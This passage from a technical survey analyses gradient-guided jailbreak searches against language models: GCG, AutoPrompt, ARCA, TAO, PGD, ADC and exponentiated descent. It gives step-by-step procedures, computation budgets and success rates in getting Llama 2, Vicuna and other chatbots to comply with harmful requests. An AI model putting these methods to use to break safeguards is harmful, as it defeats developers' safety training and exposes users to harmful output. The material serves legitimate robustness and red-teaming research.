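| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J, any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

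GBDA never exceeded 5%. Averaging helped most when the restriction to lowercase made the problem harder. But ARCA computed 32 gradients per update and AutoPrompt only one, while both ran the model on 32 candidates, so some of ARCA's advantage may come from the extra computation.

Like Carlini and colleagues, Jones and colleagues could not tell whether a failed search had missed a working prompt or whether none existed. In a test with toxic phrases, they therefore also reported success rates for only the phrases that at least one run of any method had produced. For three-token phrases on GPT-2, these rates were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. They can overstate how often the searches succeed when a solution exists, because they exclude any phrase that has a solution but that every method missed.

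ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems in the brute-force test. With 32 candidates per update and at most 50 sweeps, it runs the model on up to 50 × 10 × 32 = 16,000 candidates for a ten-token prompt. If one sequence in a million works, 16,000 random guesses would solve about 1.6% of the problems. Assuming Carlini and colleagues used similar settings, ARCA did far better than random guessing with the same number of candidates, though a million random guesses would have solved about 63%.

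### GCG

GCG stands for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Zou and colleagues started from the idea of testing every possible single-token swap and making the best one. They report that greedy search over all tokens typically performs well but takes too much computation in most settings, so GCG tests a random sample of promising swaps instead. Each step has four parts:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the token gradient at every position the adversary controls.
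2. At each position, list the k tokens with the highest estimated gains.
3. Create B candidate texts, each with one swap. For each candidate, pick a position at random and then a token at random from that position's list.
4. Run the model on all B candidates and move to the one with the highest J.

GCG uses the gradient only to choose which tokens go on the lists. It then samples candidates uniformly across positions and within each list, regardless of their estimates. Errors in the ranking therefore matter fairly little, as long as the good swaps are on the lists. A practical version also has to discard candidates whose tokens would change when converted to text and tokenized again.

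Zou and colleagues' algorithm moves to the best candidate in the batch even if it is worse than the current text. The search can therefore leave a local maximum, where a search that accepts only improvements would stay. J can also fall, so the last text is not necessarily the best one found.

At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tries swaps only there. GCG compares swaps at all positions before choosing, which Zou and colleagues call a "seemingly minor change" with a surprisingly large effect. To see why, suppose there are 20 positions, each with a list of 256 tokens, and only ten swaps raise J, all at the same position. A search that picks one position at random has a 5% chance of picking the right one, while a batch of 512 random swaps from all the lists has a 63% chance of including at least one of the ten.

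To compare the methods, Zou and colleagues optimised prompts to make a model output a given string exactly. They used 100 strings from a set whose strings averaged 16 tokens. Each method optimised 20 adversarial tokens for 500 steps. The table gives the share of exact matches and the average token-forcing loss.

| Search | Vicuna, matches | Vicuna, loss | Llama 2, matches | Llama 2, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
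| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |

GCG also got both models to comply with many requests they normally refused, though AutoPrompt came much closer to GCG when each prompt had to work for only one request.

GCG and AutoPrompt both used 512 forward passes per step to test candidates, with 256 candidate tokens for each position. AutoPrompt works on one position at a time, so it could test at most 256 different swaps per step, and at least half its passes were repeats. GCG drew from 5,120 swaps, so about 487 of its 512 would have been different. This twofold difference seems too small to explain the gap between 25% and 88%, and the choice of position probably accounts for most of it.

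The comparison with PEZ and GBDA is less fair. Each ran 16 sequences in parallel for 500 steps. If a step takes one forward and one backward pass per sequence, the total is 8,000 of each. With a backward pass counted as two forward passes, this is less than a tenth of GCG's computation. The relaxations' zero scores are therefore weak evidence of how they would do with as much computation as GCG.

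Almost every part of GCG already existed, so Zou and colleagues ask why nobody had made such an attack work before. They suspect that earlier researchers focused on classifiers, where the main difficulty was keeping the correct label unchanged. Confusing a classifier with a meaningless string proves little, and language models had only recently become capable enough for their harmful output to matter.

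The same algorithm can optimise one string for several prompts at once by adding up their losses and their token gradients. The search worked better when it began with one prompt and added another each time the string succeeded on all the earlier ones. Gradients from different models can also be added if the models share a tokenizer, because each gradient then has one entry for each token in the same vocabulary, whereas the models' embeddings have no shared coordinates. Each candidate needs a forward pass for every prompt, so a step with 512 candidates, 25 prompts and one model can take 12,800 forward passes.

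When Zou and colleagues tested the strings on models they had not optimised against, the success rate rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the loss on the original models did not rise. They took this as a sign of overfitting.

A low loss also may not produce the response the attacker wants, even on the original model. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe a GCG run that raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, but the model then finished its answer harmlessly. They kept GCG's search but replaced the fixed target with a score for whole responses sampled from the model. This roughly doubled the success rate on two Llama models, so in those cases the fixed target had been limiting the attack.

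### The cost of a run

With Zou and colleagues' settings and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the numbers for one run are:

| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible single swaps at each step | 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 |
| Swaps on the lists | 20 × 256 = 5,120 |
| Swaps tested at each step | 512 |
| Forward passes to test swaps in 500 steps | 256,000 |
| Gradient computations in 500 steps | 500 |

GCG tests 0.08% of the possible swaps at each step. Testing all of them would take 1,250 times as many forward passes, or about 320 million over the whole run.

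Nearly all the computation goes into checking candidates. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the gradient computation, including the work of building the lists, as three forward passes. Changing this figure to two or four changes the computation per step by only about 1% for large models, even with a smaller batch of 128 candidates. A better gradient estimate could therefore take several times as much computation without making a step much slower. If it allowed a smaller batch, the savings would offset the extra computation.

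A run with the default settings took roughly two hours per prompt on A100 and A6000 graphics processors, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). That is about 36 candidates per second.

Stronger defences can make a search much longer. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) treats a harmless word, "purple", as forbidden output and uses GCG to attack models trained not to say it. The best suffixes had 20 tokens and took 50 to 100 steps for two undefended models, but had 100 to 300 tokens and took 500 to 3,000 steps for the adversarially trained versions, and one of these suffixes needed a handwritten starting text. The average search took 12 hours on one A100. With the default 20 tokens and 500 steps, some of these models might have looked robust.

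Giving the search more tokens can also make attacks less successful. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) notes that every extra token enlarges the search space, while a fixed budget still covers the same number of candidates. In one experiment that penalized implausible text, attacks succeeded 34% of the time with 5 tokens, 52% with 10, and 32% with 20. The paper proposes limiting attackers by computation instead of by distance. This limit would need regular updates, because better search algorithms achieve more with the same computation.

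### GCG inside adversarial training

Zou and colleagues left open whether developers could train models to withstand GCG. The obvious approach is to use GCG as the inner maximisation in adversarial training, running new searches before every weight update. If each update used 64 harmful prompts, at two hours per prompt, the searches for one update would take 128 hours, and a thousand updates would take more than 14 years of machine time. Running the searches in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Adversarial training on images, by comparison, uses fewer than ten gradient steps per update, according to *Baseline Defenses*.

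R2D2, the discrete training method of Mazeika and colleagues, therefore uses a much shorter search. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes for each adversarial example, which matches five GCG steps with 512 candidates and one gradient computation each, or 1% of the default 500 steps. R2D2 also saves computation by refreshing its attacks only every few training steps. Xhonneux and colleagues still estimate that a whole R2D2 training run takes 299 times as much computation as their embedding-ball method.

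*Baseline Defenses* considered training on optimised strings computationally infeasible, and instead used prompts that people had written to attack a chatbot. It paired these prompts with refusals and mixed them into a model's ordinary training data. Optimised attacks succeeded 96% of the time on the model without this training and 95% to 96% of the time on the models with it.

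## How well token gradients predict good swaps, 2024 to 2026

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate tokens, and nearly all the computation goes into testing them. If the gradient ranks tokens badly, most of that computation is wasted, and picking tokens at random might work just as well.

One can test the gradient's ranking directly by taking a text from partway through a search, drawing some swaps, computing the true J for each, and checking where the gradient ranked the swaps that raise J. If the draws cover all ranks evenly, the improving swaps will also be spread evenly when the gradient carries no information, and will cluster near the top when it is a good guide.

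### Where the improving swaps rank

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) made this measurement on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They were looking for short texts that strongly activate a given latent, not trying to attack the model. A latent is a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to respond to one kind of content, such as magnets. J was the strength of the latent's activation.

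The test used 50 latents of varying difficulty from different layers. GCG had already been run for each latent on six ten-token prompts for 50 steps, and the test revisited the most and least successful of the six runs. For prompts saved during those runs, it generated 128 new candidates each. Half came from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores, as in GCG, and half from the model's predictions of which token would appear at that position. If this was done at every step, the test covered 50 latents × 2 runs × 50 steps × 64 candidates = 320,000 swaps chosen from the tokens with the best gradient scores.

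Among GCG's candidates, a token's gradient rank had little effect on how likely it was to raise the activation, but the top-ranked tokens contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain. GCG keeps only the best candidate in each batch, so a few large gains matter more than many small ones, and counting the improving swaps alone understates what the gradient contributes.

When Cardoso and colleagues instead drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, more of the improving swaps were at the favourable end of the ranking. This is compatible with the near-uniform ranks inside GCG's lists, because those lists cover so little of the ranking. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the top 1,024 are the best-ranked 0.4%. Suppose, for illustration, that a token's chance of raising J halves every 50,000 ranks. The chance would fall by only 1.4% between the top of the ranking and rank 1,024,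 which would look uniform on a chart, but by a factor of 35 across the whole vocabulary. A token from GCG's list would be about 3.6 times as likely to raise J as one drawn at random.

Among candidates that came from the model's own predictions, improving swaps were common at both the top and the very bottom of the gradient's ranking. Those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient systematically undervalues some tokens, but their chart covers only the swaps that worked. Language models predict punctuation often, so without the ranks of the failed candidates, we can't tell whether punctuation has an unusually high success rate or is just tried more often.

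Latents may also be harder to optimize with gradients than the token-forcing loss. Some respond to a single token, so the search has little guidance until it happens to try that token. On a harder set of 50 latents, GCG runs from the same starting prompt ended with activations that differed by a median of 20% of the strongest activation in a reference dataset. Mądry and colleagues saw no such variation between runs on images.

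ADAPT, the researchers' own search method, randomly chooses at each step between gradient-ranked swaps and swaps that the model predicts. It beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 latents. But it also starts from a beam search and keeps several groups of prompts separate, so we don't know how much the mixture of swaps contributed.

### Staying close to the current token

One possible cause of the noise is that GCG ranks every token, however far its embedding is from the current token's, and the flip estimate's possible error grows with the square of that distance. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *GlitchMiner* that AutoPrompt and GCG test large batches to compensate, and that a search among nearby tokens doesn't need them.

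GlitchMiner looks for glitch tokens, which a model handles so badly that it often cannot even repeat them. Its J is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction after a request to repeat the token, which is high when the model is unsure what to write. Each step works as follows:

1. Find the K = 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current token's, leaving out any already tested.
2. Estimate the entropy for each one with the straight-line approximation.
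3. Compute the exact entropy for the eight highest estimates and move to the best of them.

In the three-token example, a neighbourhood of one token around A contains only B, so the misleading estimate for C never comes up.

Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens GlitchMiner selected were glitch tokens, compared with 554 for Magikarp, an older method that looks for unusual embeddings. Detection got worse when Wu and colleagues let the search cover the whole vocabulary, and it generally declined as they increased K. It held up when they computed the exact entropy for only one token per step instead of eight.

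These results fit the explanation about distance, but a simpler explanation also fits. Earlier research had found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, so a glitch token's neighbours are good candidates whatever the gradient is, and a larger neighbourhood contains a smaller share of glitch tokens. Choosing at random among the 32 neighbours would help separate these explanations, but Wu and colleagues' ablations don't include that test.

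Staying close would also have a price in an attack on a chatbot. With the same smoothness assumption as in the error bound, a swap over a distance D can raise J by at most

‖g‖D + (β/2)D²

so a short move cannot gain much. Limiting the distance makes the estimates more accurate partly by ruling out large improvements. GlitchMiner can accept this because it wants to find many tokens one after another, while an attacker wants one text with a high J.

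### Separating direction from length

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, blame the score itself. For a swap that moves the embedding by d = e_v − e_u, the flip estimate is

g · d = ‖g‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between d and the gradient. A token can score highly because it lies in the right direction, or merely because it is far away. TAO checks the direction first:

1. At each position, compute cos θ for every token and keep the k tokens with the highest values.
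2. Sample replacements from these k tokens, with probabilities proportional to exp(g · d / γ).
3. Run the model on the sampled candidates and move to the best one.

Xu and colleagues used k = 256 and γ = 0.5. A small γ concentrates sampling on the tokens with the highest flip estimates.

For a two-dimensional example, put the current token at (0, 0) and let J(x, y) = x − (x² + y²)/4. The gradient there is (1, 0), and three other tokens are available:

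| Token | Embedding | Length of move | cos θ | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | −3.25 |
| R | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |

With k = 2, GCG shortlists Q and P, although Q lowers J. TAO shortlists P and R, which both raise J, and then samples P 88% of the time.

The smoothness assumption shows why alignment helps. If a swap has an estimated gain s and a cosine of at least η, its length is at most s/(η‖g‖). Its true gain is therefore at least

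s − (β/2) · s² / (η²‖g‖²)

which is positive if s is below 2η²‖g‖²/β. In the example, β = 0.5 and ‖g‖ = 1, so the limit is 4 for P and 1.44 for Q. P's estimate of 2 is safely below its limit, while Q's estimate of 3 is well above.

But TAO can still pick a swap that is too long. In the three-token example, B and C both lie straight up the slope from A, so both have a cosine of 1, and the sampling step picks C almost every time. The cosine filter also makes no difference when all tokens are equally far from the current one, because it then ranks them in the same order as the flip estimate.

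Xu and colleagues tested TAO's scoring rule separately from the rest of the attack. With the same target text for every method, GCG succeeded on 55% of requests and took an average of 702 steps. With TAO's rule, success rose to 65% and the average fell to 620 steps. All the success rates in this test are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 requests, so the improvement may amount to two more successes. Changing the objective raised success much more, to 100%.

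They also tried sampling GCG's candidates in proportion to exp(g · d / γ) instead of uniformly. The success rate stayed at 55%, and the average number of steps fell only to 687. This agrees with Cardoso and colleagues' finding that a token's rank within the list is a poor predictor of whether the swap will help.

### How precise the gradient has to be

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, ran GCG without computing gradients during the attack. Instead, they predicted the gradient at each adversarial token with a linear regression on the model's internal state at layer 18, which the forward pass computes anyway. For one of their two test sets, they trained the regression on 16,640 examples, which they generated by running ordinary GCG on 80 requests and making random one-token changes to the intermediate texts.

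The rest of the search was the same as in GCG, with lists of 64 tokens per position, 25 steps and an exact test of every candidate. The table compares success rates on 320 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests. The last column shows the success rates for adding random tokens without any search.

| Model and requests | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient | Random tokens, no search |
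|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

The differences between exact and predicted gradients are within the margin of error. On a newer model, Qwen3-4B, neither version succeeded on more than 5% of requests.

The predictions were probably rough. Ciosek and colleagues built similar predictors for attacks that shift the embeddings directly, and in one set of tests their average cosine with the true gradient was only 0.33 to 0.43. Errors of that size greatly weaken a search that relies entirely on the gradient. Ten steps of projected gradient descent on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded on 72.1% of HarmBench requests with exact gradients, but only 18.7% with predicted ones. GCG, by contrast, needs only some good tokens among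 the 64 on each list.

The exact gradient isn't always the best guide to a large step. In one single-step attack on embeddings, a predicted gradient succeeded on 20.7% of requests, compared with 6.1% for the exact gradient. The predicted gradient might describe the wider area better because it comes from a regression that smooths over many texts, while the exact gradient gives the slope at only one point. ARCA's averaged gradients may have helped for a similar reason. But the predicted gradient did not perform consistently, and with different settings it succeeded on only 3.4% of requests in the same kind of attack.

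These results don't establish that GCG needs no gradient information. The random tokens in the table show that the search matters, but not whether the ranking does. Because every request had the same target opening and the same initial adversarial tokens, the regression may have learned mainly which tokens tend to help with that opening, which is still useful for a search.

Ciosek and colleagues report that predicting the gradient let them attack about 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. This speed-up is hard to explain, because with 512 candidates per step, leaving out the gradient should save less than 1% of the computation. Perhaps their batches were much smaller, or their exact-gradient version was inefficient.

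### Random candidates

GCG becomes a random search when k equals the vocabulary size, because every candidate list then contains every token. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) describes the extreme case of a two-token vocabulary, where any k of 2 or more makes the ranking irrelevant, so its experiments use k = 1. Running GCG on a full-sized vocabulary with complete lists and no other changes would show what the gradient contributes, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

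The greedy random search in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) is close to GCG without the gradient. It tests a batch of random tokens at one position, accepts the best one only if it improves the objective, then moves to the next position. GCG compares swaps at all positions and can move to a worse text, so a difference in results between the two methods might have nothing to do with the gradient.

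Even without a direct comparison, there is a good argument for keeping a weak ranking. Suppose a token from GCG's lists is r times as likely to raise J as a random token, and each step tests B candidates. A random search could spend the computation for the gradient on about three more tests. The gradient therefore produces more improving swaps for the same computation if

rB > B + 3

With 512 candidates, r only has to exceed 1.006. With the 32 candidates per step that Cardoso and colleagues used in their main GCG runs, it has to exceed 1.09. Their draws from the whole vocabulary suggest that r is above 1, at least for latents.

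The gradient helps most when improving swaps are rare. If one swap in 1,000 raises J, a batch of 512 random swaps has a 40% chance of containing at least one that does. Using the gradient raises that chance to 84% if r = 3.6, as in the earlier illustration. If one swap in 20 raises J, a random batch will contain about 25 improving swaps, so the gradient is useful mainly if it finds larger improvements.

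This calculation leaves out improving tokens that the gradient wrongly ranks too low to make the lists. If those are the only improving swaps left, testing the same lists again will not help. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) studies attacks that plant a passage in a search system's documents so that it comes up for many queries. When none of the top-ranked tokens improves the passage, its method tries the next group in the ranking. If improving swaps are spread as evenly over the top thousand ranks as they were for Gemma, the next group should be nearly as likely to contain one as the first.

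## Optimising on the probability simplex, 2024 to 2026

At each step, GCG computes one gradient and then runs hundreds of forward passes to test single-token swaps. A relaxation can use the same gradient to adjust every position at once, without testing swaps. GBDA and PEZ had worked this way and mostly failed against chatbots, but from 2024 a more direct version did much better, without Gumbel noise or straight-through rounding. It feeds the model a weighted average of token embeddings at each position and updates the averaging weights with gradients, but the hard part is converting the result back to real tokens.

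### Tokens, blends and free vectors

An adversary can search over real tokens, over blends of tokens on the probability simplex, or over any vectors in embedding space. Each region contains the one before it, so

J\* ≤ J of the best blend ≤ J of the best free vectors

The blends can use the whole vocabulary, unlike the hulls of synonym sets in work on certificates. Many different blends produce the same embedding, and they may round to different tokens. In the three-token example, where A, B and C have the embeddings 0, 1 and 4, two blends reach the highest relaxed value:

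| Weights on A, B, C | Embedding z | J of the blend | Largest weight | J after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 2 | 4 | A and C tie | 0 |
| 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 2 | 4 | B | 3 |

The model receives the number 2 in both cases, so J is the same for both blends. A real model has far more freedom of this kind. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. If a blend uses every token, its weights can change in at least 27,903 independent directions without changing its embedding. The search therefore needs something besides J to push each blend towards a single token.

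### Projected gradient descent

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, adapted the standard image attack to these blends. Their method, PGD, keeps a table W with one row of token weights for each position. Each step works as follows:

1. Run the model on the blended embeddings and compute the token gradient G.
2. Update the whole table: W ← W + αG, where α is the step size.
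3. Project each row back onto the simplex.
4. If a row is spread over too many tokens, sharpen it.
5. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, run the model on those tokens, and save them if they are the best so far.

The projection in step 3 finds the nearest point whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. It subtracts the same number ψ from every entry s_v of the row and replaces negative results with zero:

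w_v = max(s_v − ψ, 0), with ψ = (μ₁ + … + μ_ρ − 1)/ρ

Here μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the entries in descending order, and ρ is the number of entries that stay positive. Any token whose entry falls below ψ gets zero weight in the blend.

Suppose the search in the three-token example starts with equal weights and α = 0.1. The embedding is 5/3 and the slope of J is 2/3, so the token gradient is (0, 2/3, 8/3). The update gives (0.333, 0.400, 0.600), and subtracting ψ = 0.111 gives (0.222, 0.289, 0.489). After more steps the weights settle at about (0.27, 0.31, 0.42). This blend has the highest possible J, 4, but rounding it gives C, where J is 0.

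Step 4 is meant to prevent this. It limits the Gini index, a measure of entropy:

Gini index = 1 − Σ w_v²

The index is 0 for a single token and 1 − 1/n for an equal blend of n tokens. Let c be the equal blend of the n tokens that still have positive weight. The squared distance from w to c is Σ w_v² − 1/n, so keeping the index at or below S means staying at least

R = √(1 − S − 1/n)

away from c. If w is closer than that, the algorithm moves it straight outwards until it is R away, then projects it onto the simplex again. (The paper's pseudocode prints this comparison the wrong way round.) The second projection can push the index back above the limit, but repeated steps eventually bring it down.

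In the example, a limit of 0.45 rules out the useless equal blend of A and C, which has an index of 0.5, and allows the useful blend of B and C, which has an index of 0.444. Tighter limits also reduce the relaxation gap. With a limit of 0.18, the best blend is 90% B and 10% C, with J = 3.51, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.51.

But a tight limit makes the search harder. If the index is below one half, one token must have more than half the weight, so the allowed region breaks into separate pieces, one around each token. A small step cannot cross between pieces. PGD tightens the limit gradually at first, then loosens and tightens it in cycles, which gives the search repeated chances to change tokens. It also returns to the best real prompt found so far if progress stalls for a while. Geisler and colleagues add in their later work on REINFORCE that they cap the length of each position's gradient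 at 20, so that an occasional huge gradient does not disrupt the following steps.

PGD can also change the number of tokens, which GBDA could not. Each position gets a number m between 0 and 1, and the algorithm adds log m to the attention scores for that position. This multiplies the position's attention weight by m before the model rescales the weights to sum to 1. At m = 0 the token has no effect, so the search can gradually remove a token by lowering m to 0 or add one by raising m from 0.

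Geisler and colleagues gave each method 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, with 100 prompts:

| Method | Success after 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

At these speeds, PGD takes about 1,700 steps in a minute and GCG takes 18. GCG's default 500 steps would take nearly half an hour, so this test covers only the beginning of a normal GCG run. Vicuna was also clearly an easy target, and the difference between 87% and 83% could be due to chance. PGD had the advantage of extensive tuning on Vicuna with 50 of the prompts. Across Vicuna and two Falcon models, Geisler and colleagues report that PGD matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time.

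The evidence that the entropy limit helps is weak. The average token-forcing loss on Vicuna was 0.092 without the entropy limit or variable length, 0.085 with variable length alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were 0.009 to 0.014, so these differences may be noise. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of PGD's improvement over GBDA to the relaxation itself, and the simplex projection already removes many tokens.

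On one Falcon prompt, the projections reduced the number of tokens with positive weight from about 65,000 to about 10 per position. For 20 positions, that still leaves 10^20 combinations. PGD sometimes needed many steps to find a better real prompt, even while it was improving the weighted blend of tokens.

### From dense blends to sparse ones

*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ADC, which limits the number of tokens in each blend instead of the entropy. Hu and colleagues had found that the loss rose sharply when they optimised a blend freely and then rounded it. An equal blend of n tokens is a squared distance of 1 − 1/n from the nearest one-hot vector, which is close to 1 when n is large. For a blend with 90% on one token and 10% on another, the squared distance is only 0.02.

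ADC tightens its limit as the attack gets closer to its target. It counts how many tokens of the target continuation the model currently predicts wrongly, and allows each position about

S = exp(number of wrong predictions)

tokens. With 11 wrong predictions, S is about 60,000, more than Llama 2's whole vocabulary, so there is no limit. With three it is 20, and with none it is 1, so every position must hold a single token. When S isn't a whole number, the positions get different limits. With one wrong prediction, S = 2.7, and of 20 positions, 14 keep three tokens and 6 keep two.

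Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient and update the weights, ignoring the simplex.
2. In each row, keep the S largest entries, set the rest and any negative ones to zero, and rescale the row to sum to 1.
3. Round to the largest weights, test the resulting tokens on the model, and stop if the attack succeeds.

After a token's weight is set to zero, the next gradient step can raise it again. Hu and colleagues avoided softmax because it makes this recovery difficult. With a softmax, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's weight, so the score hardly changes when the weight is close to zero.

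Each update also keeps 99% of the accumulated previous updates as momentum. Without momentum, success on Llama 2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%. The gradient at a single sparse blend seems to be a poor guide, much worse than an average over many blends, as with ARCA's averaged gradients.

The changing limit mattered too. The table shows success on AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests released with GCG:

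| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

Allowing only one token per position means rounding after every step, which worked much less well. But on Llama 2, even blends of three tokens never rounded to a successful attack. A relaxation can therefore be too loose to use even when it allows far fewer tokens than the whole vocabulary, and the limit depends on the model.

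ADC runs 16 searches in parallel from different random blends, for up to 5,000 steps each. Hu and colleagues count a backward pass as equal to one forward pass, because it computes gradients only for the input. By this count, each step of a search takes three passes, so ADC uses at most 240,000 passes, or 93% of GCG's total. A variant called ADC+ runs eight searches and, if they fail, runs GCG from the best result for 100 more steps. It uses at most 67% of GCG's total.

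Hu and colleagues compared the methods on 520 AdvBench requests and on 574 strings that the model had to reproduce exactly. Zephyr is another chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

| Model and task | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, requests | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Vicuna, requests | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Zephyr, requests | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama 2, exact strings | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
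| Vicuna, exact strings | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Zephyr, exact strings | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

On requests to Llama 2, ADC took an average of 11.1 minutes, compared with 20.6 for GCG. But GCG was better than ADC at making Llama 2 produce exact strings, and combining the two did far better than either alone. Hu and colleagues found that ADC slows down when the loss is low, which they attribute to its large, fixed step size. The relaxation seems good at finding a promising region, after which testing actual token swaps seems good at completing the optimisation.

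R2D2's developers used GCG in its adversarial training. Against this model, GCG succeeded on none of the HarmBench requests and ADC+ on 26.5%, so R2D2 had seemed robust partly because GCG failed to find attacks that exist. PAIR did better than either, at 57.5%.

### Multiplying the weights

Exponentiated gradient descent keeps the weights on the simplex by multiplying them instead of adding to them. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, used the update

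w_v ← w_v · exp(ηg_v) / Z

where g_v is the token gradient, η the step size (0.1 in their experiments) and Z the sum that makes the new weights add up to 1. Positive weights stay positive, so there is no need for PGD's sorting and thresholding.

An exponentiated update adds ηg_v to log w_v, apart from a constant shared by all tokens, whatever the current weight is. In ordinary gradient ascent on softmax scores, the change is also proportional to w_v, so a token with a weight of one in a million barely moves. With exponentiated updates, such a token still needs many steps to catch up, but its small weight doesn't shrink each step.

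They do not by themselves make rounding safe. In the three-token example, starting from equal weights, they end at about (0.27, 0.30, 0.42), almost the same blend that PGD reached without its entropy limit. This blend also rounds to C.

Biswas and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss. For each position, leaving out constants, the loss becomes

token-forcing loss − τH(w) + τ(−log w_max)

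where H is the entropy, w_max is the largest weight, and τ rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 during the search. The last term comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the blend and its rounded version. It is zero for a single token and grows as the largest weight shrinks.

The entropy term has the opposite effect, because subtracting H from a loss that the search minimises rewards more spread-out blends. For two tokens, the two terms without the factor τ add up to 0 for a single token, 0 for an equal blend, and −0.28 for a blend of about 78% and 22%. As written, they favour an uneven blend over a real token. When Biswas and colleagues switched on both terms, the average largest weight rose markedly. The formula predicts this for a search that starts from very dense blends, but the researchers did not test the divergence term alone,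 which might work better.

They also prove that the basic update converges for models with a smooth loss, but the proof doesn't cover the version in their experiments, which uses the Adam optimiser. Convergence would not solve the rounding problem anyway, as the three-token example shows.

The table gives success rates on 200 harmful requests. "Free vectors" means gradient descent on the embeddings, followed by rounding to the nearest tokens.

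| Model | GCG | PGD | Free vectors | Exponentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 19.0% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25.0% | 19.5% | 50.5% |
| MPT | 43.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 45.5% |

Exponentiated descent succeeded most often on every model, and the search over free vectors, the loosest of these relaxations, succeeded least often. On Falcon and MPT, exponentiated descent beat GCG by only five or six requests. The success rates are much lower than in Hu and colleagues' tests, partly because a response counted as a success only if two automated judges both rated it harmful.

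Biswas and colleagues gave all the methods the same number of steps, but a GCG step with 512 candidates takes roughly 170 times as many passes through the model as an exponentiated step. It is therefore impressive that the exponentiated method matched or beat GCG. PGD's lower scores don't contradict Geisler and colleagues, who compared the methods by time rather than by steps. Biswas and colleagues also had to write their own version of PGD, because no public code was available.

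### An embedding that no longer works after rounding

Vectors optimised without constraints can lie far outside the convex hull of the token embeddings. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* optimises a vector that, when placed before a maths problem, makes an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model keep writing expressions of self-doubt. On all 50 test problems, the model ran until it hit the length limit. The vector stopped working after it was rounded to a token, and the paper tests why. Rounding typically returned the loss to its level before training.

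Perhaps the vector worked only at one exact point. To check, the researchers trained two vectors e₁ and e₂ from different random starts and tested points on the line between them:

e(α) = (1 − α)e₁ + αe₂, for α from 0 to 1

The loss stayed low near both ends of the line, so small errors in either vector raised it little. Rounding every point on the line to its nearest token made the loss high everywhere, including at the ends, because it moved the vectors outside these low-loss regions.

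They next tried to widen the tolerance by adding random noise during training. The search still converged with noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each coordinate, ten times the spread of values in the model's embedding table. But the loss after rounding remained high at every noise level.

A vector can tolerate random noise and still stop working when it is rounded. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost entirely perpendicular to any particular direction, so it has little effect on the component that makes the vector work. Rounding moves the vector in one specific direction and may remove that component.

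Finally, the researchers rounded the vector to a token every 300 steps and continued training from there. The loss recovered each time but jumped again at the next rounding, and the jumps did not get smaller. Other measures of distance did not help, nor did reducing the number of dimensions before rounding or using ten vectors instead of one.

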